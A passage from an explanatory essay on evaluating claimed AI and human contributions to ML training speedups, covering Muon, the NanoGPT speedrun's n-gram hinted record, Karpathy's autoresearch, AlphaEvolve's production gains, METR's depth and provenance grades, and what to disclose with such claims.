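This is the matrix that Muon approximates. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse pointed out the connection in 2024. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues had orthogonalised updates in 2022, but with a full singular value decomposition. Muon's inventors made the operation fast enough for a contest that measures time, and they averaged the updates before orthogonalising them rather than after.

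Larger models needed two corrections, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in February 2025. The first was weight decay, because without it some weights grew too large over long runs. The second was to rescale the updates. If a layer's matrix has A rows and B columns, a typical entry of UVᵀ has size 1/√max(A, B), which is 0.018 for a 768 × 3,072 matrix but only 0.008 for a 4,096 × 16,384 matrix. At the same learning rate, each weight in the larger layer would therefore change less than half as much. Moonshot multiplied each update by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which makes the typical size the same for every layer and close to that of AdamW's updates.

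Moonshot reported that, with these corrections, Muon needed about 52% of the computing power that AdamW did. This is the company's own estimate, from models with up to about 1.5 billion parameters, and it is much more favourable to Muon than the results of Wen and colleagues or Qiu and colleagues.

In July 2025, about nine months after record 3, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with a version of Muon. During development, the attention logits, the raw scores that decide how much one token attends to another, grew to over 1,000 and threatened to make training unstable. Smaller models hadn't shown this problem. Moonshot added a rule that shrinks the weights responsible whenever a logit exceeds 100. Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, used Muon for most of the 355 billion parameters in GLM-4.5.

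These two models show that Muon can train models thousands of times larger than the speedrun's, but not how much it saves at that size. Neither company has published a full-size comparison with AdamW, which would have required training each model twice. METR uses Muon as its example of a speedrun method whose benefits might grow with scale, but *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* finds no speedrun method whose benefits clearly do. Muon's wide adoption doesn't show that its benefits grow with scale, since engineers would also adopt an optimiser with a steady advantage of 10%.

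### The 6.7-second record

The largest relative improvement in the speedrun's history raises harder questions about whether it works elsewhere. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reports cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.702, or 83.2%. Brunborg calls this a larger improvement than all those since 2025 combined. That is true in relative terms, since the earlier records cut the time by 81.4%, from 214.2 seconds to 39.9. But this record saves only 33 seconds, compared with 174 for the earlier ones.

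Brunborg's time is self-reported, so it should count as a claimed record until the contest's maintainers have verified it and merged the pull request. Brunborg also presents the work as human-made, so it isn't evidence of what AI agents can invent unless a log shows that an agent supplied part of the idea.

The method uses the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle while the GPUs trained the model. The CPUs go through 37 billion tokens of text and build a table of which tokens follow each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens). When the model predicts the next token, the program looks up the tokens just before it in the table and gives the model the most common continuations as hints. The model learns during training how much weight to give them.

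Parameter Golf entries have used a simpler version, which shows when a hint is worth having. If the model gives the hinted token a probability p, the program multiplies p by e^β and then divides all the probabilities by

Z = 1 + p(e^β − 1),

so that they add up to 1 again. With p = 0.2 and β = 1, the hinted token's probability rises to about 0.40. A correct hint lowers the loss on that token by 0.70, and a wrong one raises it by 0.30. The hint therefore helps on average if it is right more than 30% of the time.

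Long n-grams easily pass this test when they occur in the table at all. The validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. On such passages, a model without hints has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6, so it typically gives the right token a probability of 1% to 3%. With hints, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, or a probability of 83% to 97%. Brunborg says most of the gain comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

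### What the hints draw on

People have combined counts of word sequences with neural networks for as long as neural language models have existed. In 2003, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues improved one of the first such models by averaging its predictions with those of a model that counted three-word sequences. The later hashed tables in fastText, Engram and the speedrun's record 62 are similar but store learned numbers instead of counts. The record just before Brunborg's already used a hashed n-gram table with 84.6 million rows.

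The closest precedents are models that look up text when they make a prediction. In 2019, Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and let it look up similar passages in a set of 3 billion tokens. It predicted better than a model trained on all 3 billion. DeepMind's RETRO, from 2021, was trained to use passages retrieved from a database of up to 2 trillion tokens.

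Fast search over huge collections of text isn't new either. *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025) describes infini-gram, a tool that finds n-grams in trillions of tokens. Its developers had already used its counts to improve neural models' predictions. Brunborg's main addition seems to be building and using such a table fast enough to win a contest that lasts seconds.

### What the time now measures

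A few months into the speedrun, Ecosyste.ms recorded the repository's description as "GPT-2 (124M) quality in 5B tokens". Brunborg's table alone draws on more than seven times that much text. The contest's rules have long measured time, not tokens, so this doesn't disqualify the entry, but it changes what a faster time means.

The limit on model size doesn't rule out the table. An older copy of the README at Ecosyste.ms specifies a model "with 124M active parameters", meaning parameters the model uses for a given token. The table may hold billions of entries, but a lookup reads only a few of them per token. A later README, in snimu's copy of the contest repository on GitHub, describes the goal more broadly as finding the fastest algorithm that trains a language model to the target loss.

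The rule against changing the stream of data is more of a problem. Contestants following the older README download 18 files of FineWeb text, about 1.8 billion tokens, while the hint table uses about 37 billion, roughly 20 times as many. The maintainers could reasonably decide that the rule covers only the tokens the model trains on, or that it covers any text the program reads. They would also have to decide whether building the table counts towards the time. At two bytes per token, the table's text takes up 74 gigabytes, so reading it within 6.7 seconds would require about 11 gigabytes per second. A server can easily read that fast from memory, but hardly from a single disk.

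Even a valid time may no longer show how quickly a model learns. Suppose that 20% of the validation tokens have good hints, and that an ordinary model at the target has a loss of 1.5 on those tokens and 3.725 on the rest:

0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 3.725 = 3.28.

If hints lower the loss on text with a match to 0.2, the model can stop training with a loss of 4.05 on the rest and still average 3.28. Its predictions for the rest would then be much worse than GPT-2's. With these made-up numbers, much of the time saved would come from the model having to learn less.

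Overhead also takes up a larger share of very short runs. *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* warns that the measured time includes loading data and warming up kernels, and recommends measuring arithmetic operations and the amount of training text instead. One second of overhead was 0.04% of the original 45 minutes but is 15% of 6.7 seconds.

Still, retrieval is a legitimate way to build a language model, and it can help larger models too. Brunborg cites research by Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues, who found that models were worse at answering a question when fewer training documents contained the relevant facts. Retrieval helped RETRO models with up to 7 billion parameters.

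The improvement is hard to transfer to large models because the hint table needs so much extra text. The October 2025 record run used 0.73 billion training tokens, and a 6.7-second run very likely uses fewer, so the hint table covers at least 50 times as much text as the model trains on. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. A table covering 50 times that much text would need 775 trillion tokens, far more than anyone has used to train a model. A table built from the training text itself might still help, but we can infer little about how much from Brunborg's 83%.

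Parameter Golf's 16-megabyte limit left no room for a large table, so its entries give some idea of how much n-gram hints help when storage is scarce. One April 2026 entry, from the same collection as unnir's, used n-gram predictors to adjust the model's probabilities and gained only 0.0028 bits per byte, on a score of 1.1078. Small gains still mattered in that contest, and the top entry on the final leaderboard, as copied in CodeSOTA's *parameter golf*, also used n-grams and scored 1.0565.

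A good transfer test for Brunborg's method would build the table from different amounts of text, ranging from the amount the model trains on to the full 37 billion tokens. It should also check how much of the gain comes from near-copies of the validation pages. FineWeb's developers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so the same page can appear several times with small changes. The reviewer could delete every document that shares a long passage with the validation text, rebuild the table and measure the loss again. Tobias Norlund and colleagues found in 2023 that most of RETRO's gain came from tokens that overlapped between its database and the test text.

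### Autoresearch on nanochat

Karpathy tested transfer more directly in March 2026, when he let an agent tune nanochat for about two days with his autoresearch loop. The agent found about 20 changes that lowered the validation loss of a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer model and reported that all of them carried over. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2's CORE score by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

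Nanochat makes a model wider as it gets deeper, so doubling the number of layers multiplies the parameters in those layers by about eight. If the training text grows in proportion, the larger model needs roughly 64 times as much computation to train. The project is designed to expose tricks that work at only one size. Users choose the depth, the program calculates the other settings from it, and Karpathy accepts only changes that work at every depth.

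The 11% gain is good evidence that the changes help as a group, although it is Karpathy's own measurement. The evidence that every change carried over is weaker. The gain averages less than 0.6% for each of the 20 changes, and detecting effects that small would take many repeated runs of the larger model for each change. Some of the changes could have no effect on the larger model, or slow its training slightly, without anyone noticing. The test also used the same code, data and type of GPU, so it shows only that the improvement transfers to a larger model.

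Karpathy didn't present the changes as new methods, and said the work wasn't groundbreaking research yet. The agent noticed a scaling factor was missing from the attention layers, added regularisation to some embeddings that had none, and retuned the optimiser and the initial weights. An experienced engineer would recognise all of these. They also saved less time than Karpathy's switch to a better training dataset shortly before. Nanochat's training time had fallen from 3.04 hours in January to about two in early March, and he attributed most of that to the new dataset.

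### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google DeepMind could test AlphaEvolve's results in production, where an improvement has to work on whatever jobs arrive. In May 2025, it reported three savings tested this way, alongside the matrix multiplication result.

One example is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are still free, leaving processors that new jobs can't use. AlphaEvolve wrote a short function that scores how well a job fits each machine's free resources. Before Google deployed the function, AlphaEvolve's developers tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that had not been used in the search. Google says the function has recovered an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources, and that measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator.

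AlphaEvolve also sped up the kernels that multiply matrices when Google trains its Gemini models. A chip has to cut large matrices into tiles that fit into its fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tile size. The developers collected matrix shapes from real use, ran the search on half of them and kept the other half for testing. The kernels ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one Google's engineers had designed, and Google says this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

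The large difference between those two percentages is normal. If the kernels take up a share f of the training time, making them 1.23 times as fast saves

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187 × f.

A total saving of 1% therefore implies that f is about 5%. This is only a rough check, because the average speedup covers many matrix shapes and Gemini may use some of them more than others, but it shows the two figures are compatible. Reporting only the 23% would make the change seem far more valuable to someone who trains models than it is.

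The third saving has the narrowest evidence. AlphaEvolve made an attention kernel about 32% faster by editing the low-level code a compiler had produced for it. This figure applies to one configuration of one model on GPUs. Google's engineers confirmed that the new code gives correct results, but a different model or a new version of the compiler could remove the gain.

Engineers have long adjusted tile sizes and written rules for placing jobs, so neither of the first two savings depends on a new general method. Both savings are valuable because Google runs so many machines. Google published no comparison with a plain automated search over tile sizes, so it is hard to say how much of the 23% needed AlphaEvolve.

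All these production figures are self-reported, and outsiders can't reproduce them because the workloads and most of the code are private. METR (2026) points out that it is hard to weigh contributions like AlphaEvolve's against human effort, and that companies tend to report successes. Google has not said how many of AlphaEvolve's other proposals failed when its engineers tried them in production.

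## Grading the contribution and wording the verdict

After the earlier checks, a reviewer knows how large the gain is, which part of the change causes it, what was already public and where else the improvement works. The reviewer still has to judge how substantial an idea the improvement required, which no measurement can settle. In April 2026, METR tried to judge this for every record in the NanoGPT speedrun, and its attempt shows how to do it and where it can go wrong.

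### Depth and provenance

METR gave each of the 77 records one grade for depth (how non-obvious the idea is) and one for provenance (where it came from).

| Scale | Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Shallow | Trivial use of a library, or tuning a setting | Record 18 lowered a cap on the model's raw output scores from 30 to 15 |
| Depth | Moderate | An adaptation that requires expertise | Record 46 increased the batch size in three phases during training |
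| Depth | Deep | A novel idea, or a non-obvious use of one from another field | Record 62 added hashed token pairs at every layer |
| Depth | Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Record 3 introduced Muon |
| Provenance | Imported | Direct use of a technique from a paper or library | Record 29 adopted FlashAttention 3 |
| Provenance | Adapted | Existing work with significant changes | Record 11 borrowed its pattern of skip connections from U-Net, an image-processing network |
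| Provenance | Invented | The core idea originated in the speedrun | Record 58 introduced Paired Head Attention, for which METR saw no clear precedent |

These definitions suit human contestants better than agents. If an agent without internet access worked out a published technique by itself, "imported" would correctly indicate that the technique already existed but misleadingly suggest that the agent took it from a source. A verdict on an AI contribution should therefore state separately what was already public and how the agent came to the idea.

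### Which kinds of change produced the speedup

By METR's count, imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and invented ideas 1.6 times. These factors multiply:

6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6 ≈ 32.

This matches the total speedup of 31 apart from rounding. Because the speedups multiply, dividing the credit means comparing their logarithms. By that measure, imported ideas account for a little over half of the progress, adapted ideas about a third, and invented ideas about a seventh.

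Shallow and moderate changes together gave a factor of about 21. That leaves 31 / 21 ≈ 1.5 for the deep ideas and breakthroughs.

Much of the apparent advantage of borrowing over inventing comes from timing. The first 20 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 2.99, a factor of 15, and Muon was the only invention among them. At that stage the script lacked many standard techniques, so contestants could make large gains by adding them. The next 57 records cut the time by a further factor of only about 2.1, and METR grades a third of them as invented.

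A rough calculation suggests that the later inventions did as well as the borrowed changes of the same period. Muon's first record gave a factor of 1.26, which leaves 1.6 / 1.26 ≈ 1.27 for the other inventions. Spread over about 19 records, that is 1.3% each. The average for all 57 later records is also 1.3%.

Grading each record separately also gives too little credit to an invention that others build on. According to the record history in ecosyste.ms' copy of the README, record 4 improved Muon and record 6 divided Muon's work among the GPUs. Neither would have been possible without record 3, and together the three sped up training by a factor of 1.63.

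### The four records credited to AI

The agents behind the four jointly credited records were specialised research systems that companies or teams had built, not general coding assistants:

- Hiverge (record 32) improved how the GPUs share the work and added the skip-connection gate that starts at 0.18.
- Locus, from Intology (record 60), combined the cap on the output scores and the calculation of the loss in a single GPU kernel.
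- Aster, from Aster Lab (record 69), improved how kernels read and write memory.
- Station, from Dualverse AI (record 72), raised the lowest value of the learning rate and started training on shorter sequences.

METR grades all four as shallow or moderate, and as imported or adapted. It doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because recent human records picked at random would look much the same.

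The small number of records alone justifies this caution. If a third of recent human records are inventions, four records drawn at random would include no invention about 20% of the time, since (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20. That probability would fall below 5% only with at least eight AI records without an invention. If only one human record in ten were deep, reaching the same threshold would take 29 AI records without a deep idea.

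METR also didn't know how closely people directed the agents, how many attempts failed or how much computing power the runs used. An agent that found record 69 on its third attempt would be much more impressive than one that needed 30,000, but their entries could be identical.

In June 2026, Wang (2026) reported on X that AI work by a group called Recursive had cut the main track's record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34. That 3.0% gain would be twice what METR's best agent achieved, but the two record times alone aren't enough to grade the idea behind it.

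### Weak points in the grades

One researcher at METR graded the records with the help of Claude Code. Another grader might have disagreed, and METR reports no second set of grades.

Hindsight is a particular problem because a grader reads the code that worked and sees little of the search that led to it, and so can underestimate the work involved. In its July study, METR asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate how many hours each record had taken, based on the code, the discussion and the timing logs. METR warned the model about hindsight in the prompt and told it that a five-line change could represent weeks of work, but the model still estimated about 7 hours for record 46. The contributor reported 40, spent mostly on reading and experiments.

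A grader's estimates can be consistent and still be wrong. Across the six records that METR could check, the model's estimates were 37% too low in total. Yet when the model estimated a record as a whole and then as the sum of its separate code changes, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.88.

METR's definition of a breakthrough raises a different problem because it requires wide adoption, which no idea from last month can have yet. Muon couldn't have met this condition in October 2024, when it set its first record. Someone who grades recent work should leave adoption out of the depth grade and report it separately.

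The line between "adapted" and "invented" is also unclear. METR grades Muon and the hashed token pairs as invented but the U-Net skip connections as adapted, although in all three cases someone substantially changed a known idea. Moving only Muon to "adapted" would raise the factor for adapted ideas from 3.0 to about 3.8 and lower the factor for inventions from 1.6 to about 1.3.

Many records also contain several changes but get only one grade on each scale. Record 5 combined four changes, including a new activation function and a different way of normalising attention, and cut the time by 32%. Record 62 combined the hashed pairs with a bug fix and a longer final phase in which the learning rate falls. ClassicLarry notes that the bug came in with Paired Head Attention (record 58), so about half a second of record 62's gain came from repairing the earlier record and is unrelated to the depth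 of the hashing idea.

### Blind grading by two experts

Even with clear definitions, reasonable graders can disagree. One example is the human record of 81.2 seconds from May 2026, described in *modded nanoGPT WR*. Three students at Yale took a known attention method called Exclusive Self-Attention and applied it in every attention layer without paired heads. They gave each head a learned gate, tanh(α), with a value between −1 and 1. This let them cut 30 training steps. One expert might call the change adapted and moderate, because it took dozens of failed experiments to find. Another might call it imported and shallow, because adding a learned gate to an existing method is a standard trick.

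Two experts who grade independently, without knowing who made each change, would make such disagreements visible. This could work as follows:

1. Split each entry into the parts that ablations show to matter.
2. Describe each part without its author, date, name or measured gain. Remove comments from the code, because language models often have a recognisable way of writing them.
3. Mix AI and human changes from the same period, and add ideas that failed.
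4. Ask each expert which changes they would have tried and which they expect to help. Then give them the table of earlier sources and ask for the depth and provenance grades.
5. Publish both sets of grades and how often they agree.

Including failed ideas reduces hindsight bias, because the experts can't assume that everything they see worked. If they confidently pick out the successful ideas, those ideas were probably fairly obvious. For recent records, the best experts are people who train language models but don't follow the speedrun closely. They should mark any change they recognise, because some changes, such as Muon, are too well known for anyone in the field to grade blind.

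Simple agreement can look better than it is, because two graders who call nearly everything shallow will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of changes on which the experts agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose each expert grades 60% of the changes as shallow, 30% as moderate and 10% as deep. By chance, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% of them. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With agreement that modest, a claim that one agent's ideas are "moderate" and another's are "shallow" would mean little.

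### What the maintainer made of the agents' changes

In its July 2026 study, METR ran the agents itself, so it knew what they had tried and how much they had spent. The six runs used models ranging from Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Each run started from record 78 and was limited to five days and $10,000. Agents often stop after little effort, so the harness kept prompting them to continue.

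METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the main changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 would be worth merging into the contest's code. The re-validated gains were about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5. The gains in the table are estimates from the search, before re-validation.

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorten the schedule from 1,450 to 1,390 steps and give the stage with long texts a larger share | 0.6–0.8% | Merge, good |
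| Opus 4.8 | Use a shorter attention window in the third stage | About 0.6% | Merge, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Widen an attention window in the extension at the end | 0.1% | Merge, less general |
| Opus 4.8 | Train past the end of the schedule until the loss reaches the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| Opus 4.8 | Prevent occasional memory crashes during compilation | About 0% | Reject, no impact |
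| GPT-5.5 | Use a running average of the output layer's weights for the final check | 0.5% | Merge, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Load the training data faster | 0.4% | Merge, good |
| GPT-5.5 | Freeze some small groups of parameters for the last 40 or so steps | 0.1–0.2% | Merge, less general |
| GPT-5.5 | Train for longer at the final learning rate | 0.1% | Merge, less general |
| GPT-5.5 | Freeze the feed-forward layers when the loss is close to the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |

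The maintainer would merge seven of the ten changes, which agrees with METR's figure of roughly 70%. METR puts the mergeable share of the speedup lower, at about 60% for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5. Adding up the estimates in the table gives about 70% for both models. One gets close to METR's figures by subtracting the rejected gains from the smaller totals that held up in re-validation:

Opus 4.8: (1.5 − 0.55) / 1.5 ≈ 63%

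GPT-5.5: (1.0 − 0.5) / 1.0 = 50%

This calculation assumes that the rejected changes kept their full gains and that only the gains from the other changes shrank. If all the gains shrank equally, the share would stay at about 70%. Depending on the assumption, the mergeable improvement is 0.9–1.1% for Opus 4.8 and 0.5–0.7% for GPT-5.5.

The order of the two models also depends on which changes we count. GPT-5.5 is ahead if we count only the changes the maintainer rated as good, with an estimated 0.9% against about 0.7% for Opus 4.8.

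A change can be worth merging without being new. The maintainer called GPT-5.5's data loader the "coolest one" of the batch, although faster data loading is a familiar kind of improvement. The maintainer thought most of what the agents explored had little novelty, and described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. On METR's April scale, most of the changes would probably count as shallow and a few as moderate.

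The maintainer knew that agents had written all ten changes and wasn't asked to compare them with a mixed set of human ones. METR notes that big gains have become harder for anyone to find, so some recent human entries might also have looked like knob-fiddling.

### What the expenditure horizon adds

METR measures these gains in money using the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. METR assumes that human improvement grows in proportion to spending, so dividing the horizon by the assumed human cost of a 1% improvement gives the agent's percentage improvement at that budget. Repeating this for all three costs that METR considered shows how the agents' improvement changes with spending.

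| Assumed human cost per 1% | Opus 4.8's horizon | Improvement by then | GPT-5.5's horizon | Improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

GPT-5.5 made nearly all its progress with the first $2,300 and gained almost nothing from the next $7,000. Opus 4.8's horizon in the last row is beyond its $10,000 spending limit, so that figure is an extrapolation.

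Raising the assumed human cost from $1,000 to $2,500 multiplies Opus 4.8's horizon by more than 27. METR argues that a yardstick is still useful for summarising a whole curve in one number. That is reasonable for comparing agents if their ranking doesn't depend on the assumed cost, but readers can learn very little from a single dollar figure without knowing that cost.

These horizons also include changes the maintainer would reject. Applying METR's mergeable shares reduces Opus 4.8's improvement to 0.9% and GPT-5.5's to 0.5%. At $2,500 per 1% improvement, their horizons could then be at most about $2,250 and $1,250.

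GPU experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its harness used them inefficiently. But cheaper experiments might not raise the horizon much, because the agents mostly stopped finding improvements before they ran out of money. METR estimates the total human effort on the speedrun at about $250,000 and concludes that agents working alone had so far made little difference to the speedrun's progress.

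That conclusion applies to the models METR tested, which, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, didn't include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On the optimiser track, where Prime Intellect tested newer models, Opus 4.8 closed 39.4% of the gap to the human record and Fable 5 closed 81.7%. By November 2026, METR's researchers were describing capabilities relevant to AI research as harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

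The horizon also doesn't measure work that people and agents do together. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, largely through human researchers using it as an assistant. So AI can have a large effect on research even if an agent working alone has a low horizon.

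### Small gains and deep ideas

Judging by the human records, a gain of 1% isn't too small to contain a deep idea. In METR's estimates, a 1% speedup took about two hours of work if the change was imported and roughly eight times as long if it was invented, so inventions tended to give less speedup for the same work.

The factor of eight is uncertain because it comes from the language model's estimates of hours. METR's prompt told the model that invented techniques usually require more exploration, which could have produced part of the difference by itself. The contributors' own reports show no such pattern:

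| Record | Speedup | Hours reported | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 (imported) | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 (adapted) | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 (adapted) | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
| 58 (invented) | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |

The imported change took the most work per 1% of speedup, and the invention took less than most. Six records are too few to show that inventions generally take less work, but they do show that you can tell little about a change from the size of its gain. Record 34 took 25 hours, mostly spent studying the behavior of the model's attention heads, and saved 0.7%. Record 43 was a one-line change based on an existing paper and saved nearly twice as much.

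Opus 4.8's 1.5% improvement is close to the 1.6% average for these six human records. The reason to call its changes shallow is that they mostly adjust schedules and attention windows, not that the gain is small.

### What to disclose with a claim

Much of the uncertainty about the four AI-credited records comes from information that only their makers have. Anyone who announces an agent's contribution as new should publish at least the following:

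- **Attempts.** How many runs and variants the agent tried, including failures and abandoned runs, and how the final entry was chosen. For record 58, the contributor told METR of a bank of about 30 ideas, most of which failed.
- **Compute.** The GPU hours, the cost of the language model and the time the search took, with separate figures for the search and the final checks.
- **Human steps.** The full prompts, the example files, every message during the run, and any edits people made to the code afterwards.
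- **Sources read.** The files, websites and earlier entries that the agent could open, those that it did open, and the model's version and training cutoff.
- **Searches made.** Who looked for earlier versions, when and where, which descriptions they searched for, and the closest match they found.

Prime Intellect came close to this after its May 2026 experiment, when it released the agents' notes, run logs, scripts and configuration files. A company that can't publish its code could still report the number of attempts, the total cost and the results of its search for earlier work.

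### Three sample verdicts

A claim that fails re-validation needs no grade for novelty. For the others, the verdict should name the specific part that is new, the closest earlier work and the conditions under which someone measured the gain. Three cases from the earlier checks could read like this:

> **Known method, newly applied.** GPT-5.5 used a running average of the output layer's weights when it checked the final loss. Weight averaging is a standard technique, and only its use in this script is new. METR estimated that the change saved 0.5% of the training time compared with record 78, but re-validated only the whole script. Nobody has reported a test on other models.

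> Record 62 of the NanoGPT speedrun, a human entry, is a **known idea, substantially adapted**. It hashes each pair of neighbouring tokens to look up learned information about the pair, which it gives to the model. fastText (2016) and Engram (January 2026) already used hashed tables in similar ways. The speedrun's version uses only pairs and adds the result at every layer. Its author attributes 5.1 of the 5.6 seconds saved to this change.

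> AlphaEvolve found an algorithm that multiplies two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications and also works when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. A search of the literature on such algorithms **found no earlier one** that works in the same setting with fewer than 49. Older methods use 48 or even 46 multiplications but don't work on blocks, and a 2022 algorithm with 47 works only in characteristic 2.

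A headline can shorten each verdict as long as it keeps the qualifier. For the third case, "AI improves on Strassen's method for 4×4 complex matrices, including those made of blocks" is correct. "AI finds a faster way to multiply 4×4 matrices" would be wrong because it leaves out the condition about blocks. For the first case, "GPT-5.5 speeds up a training script with weight averaging" works because it doesn't imply that the agent invented anything.
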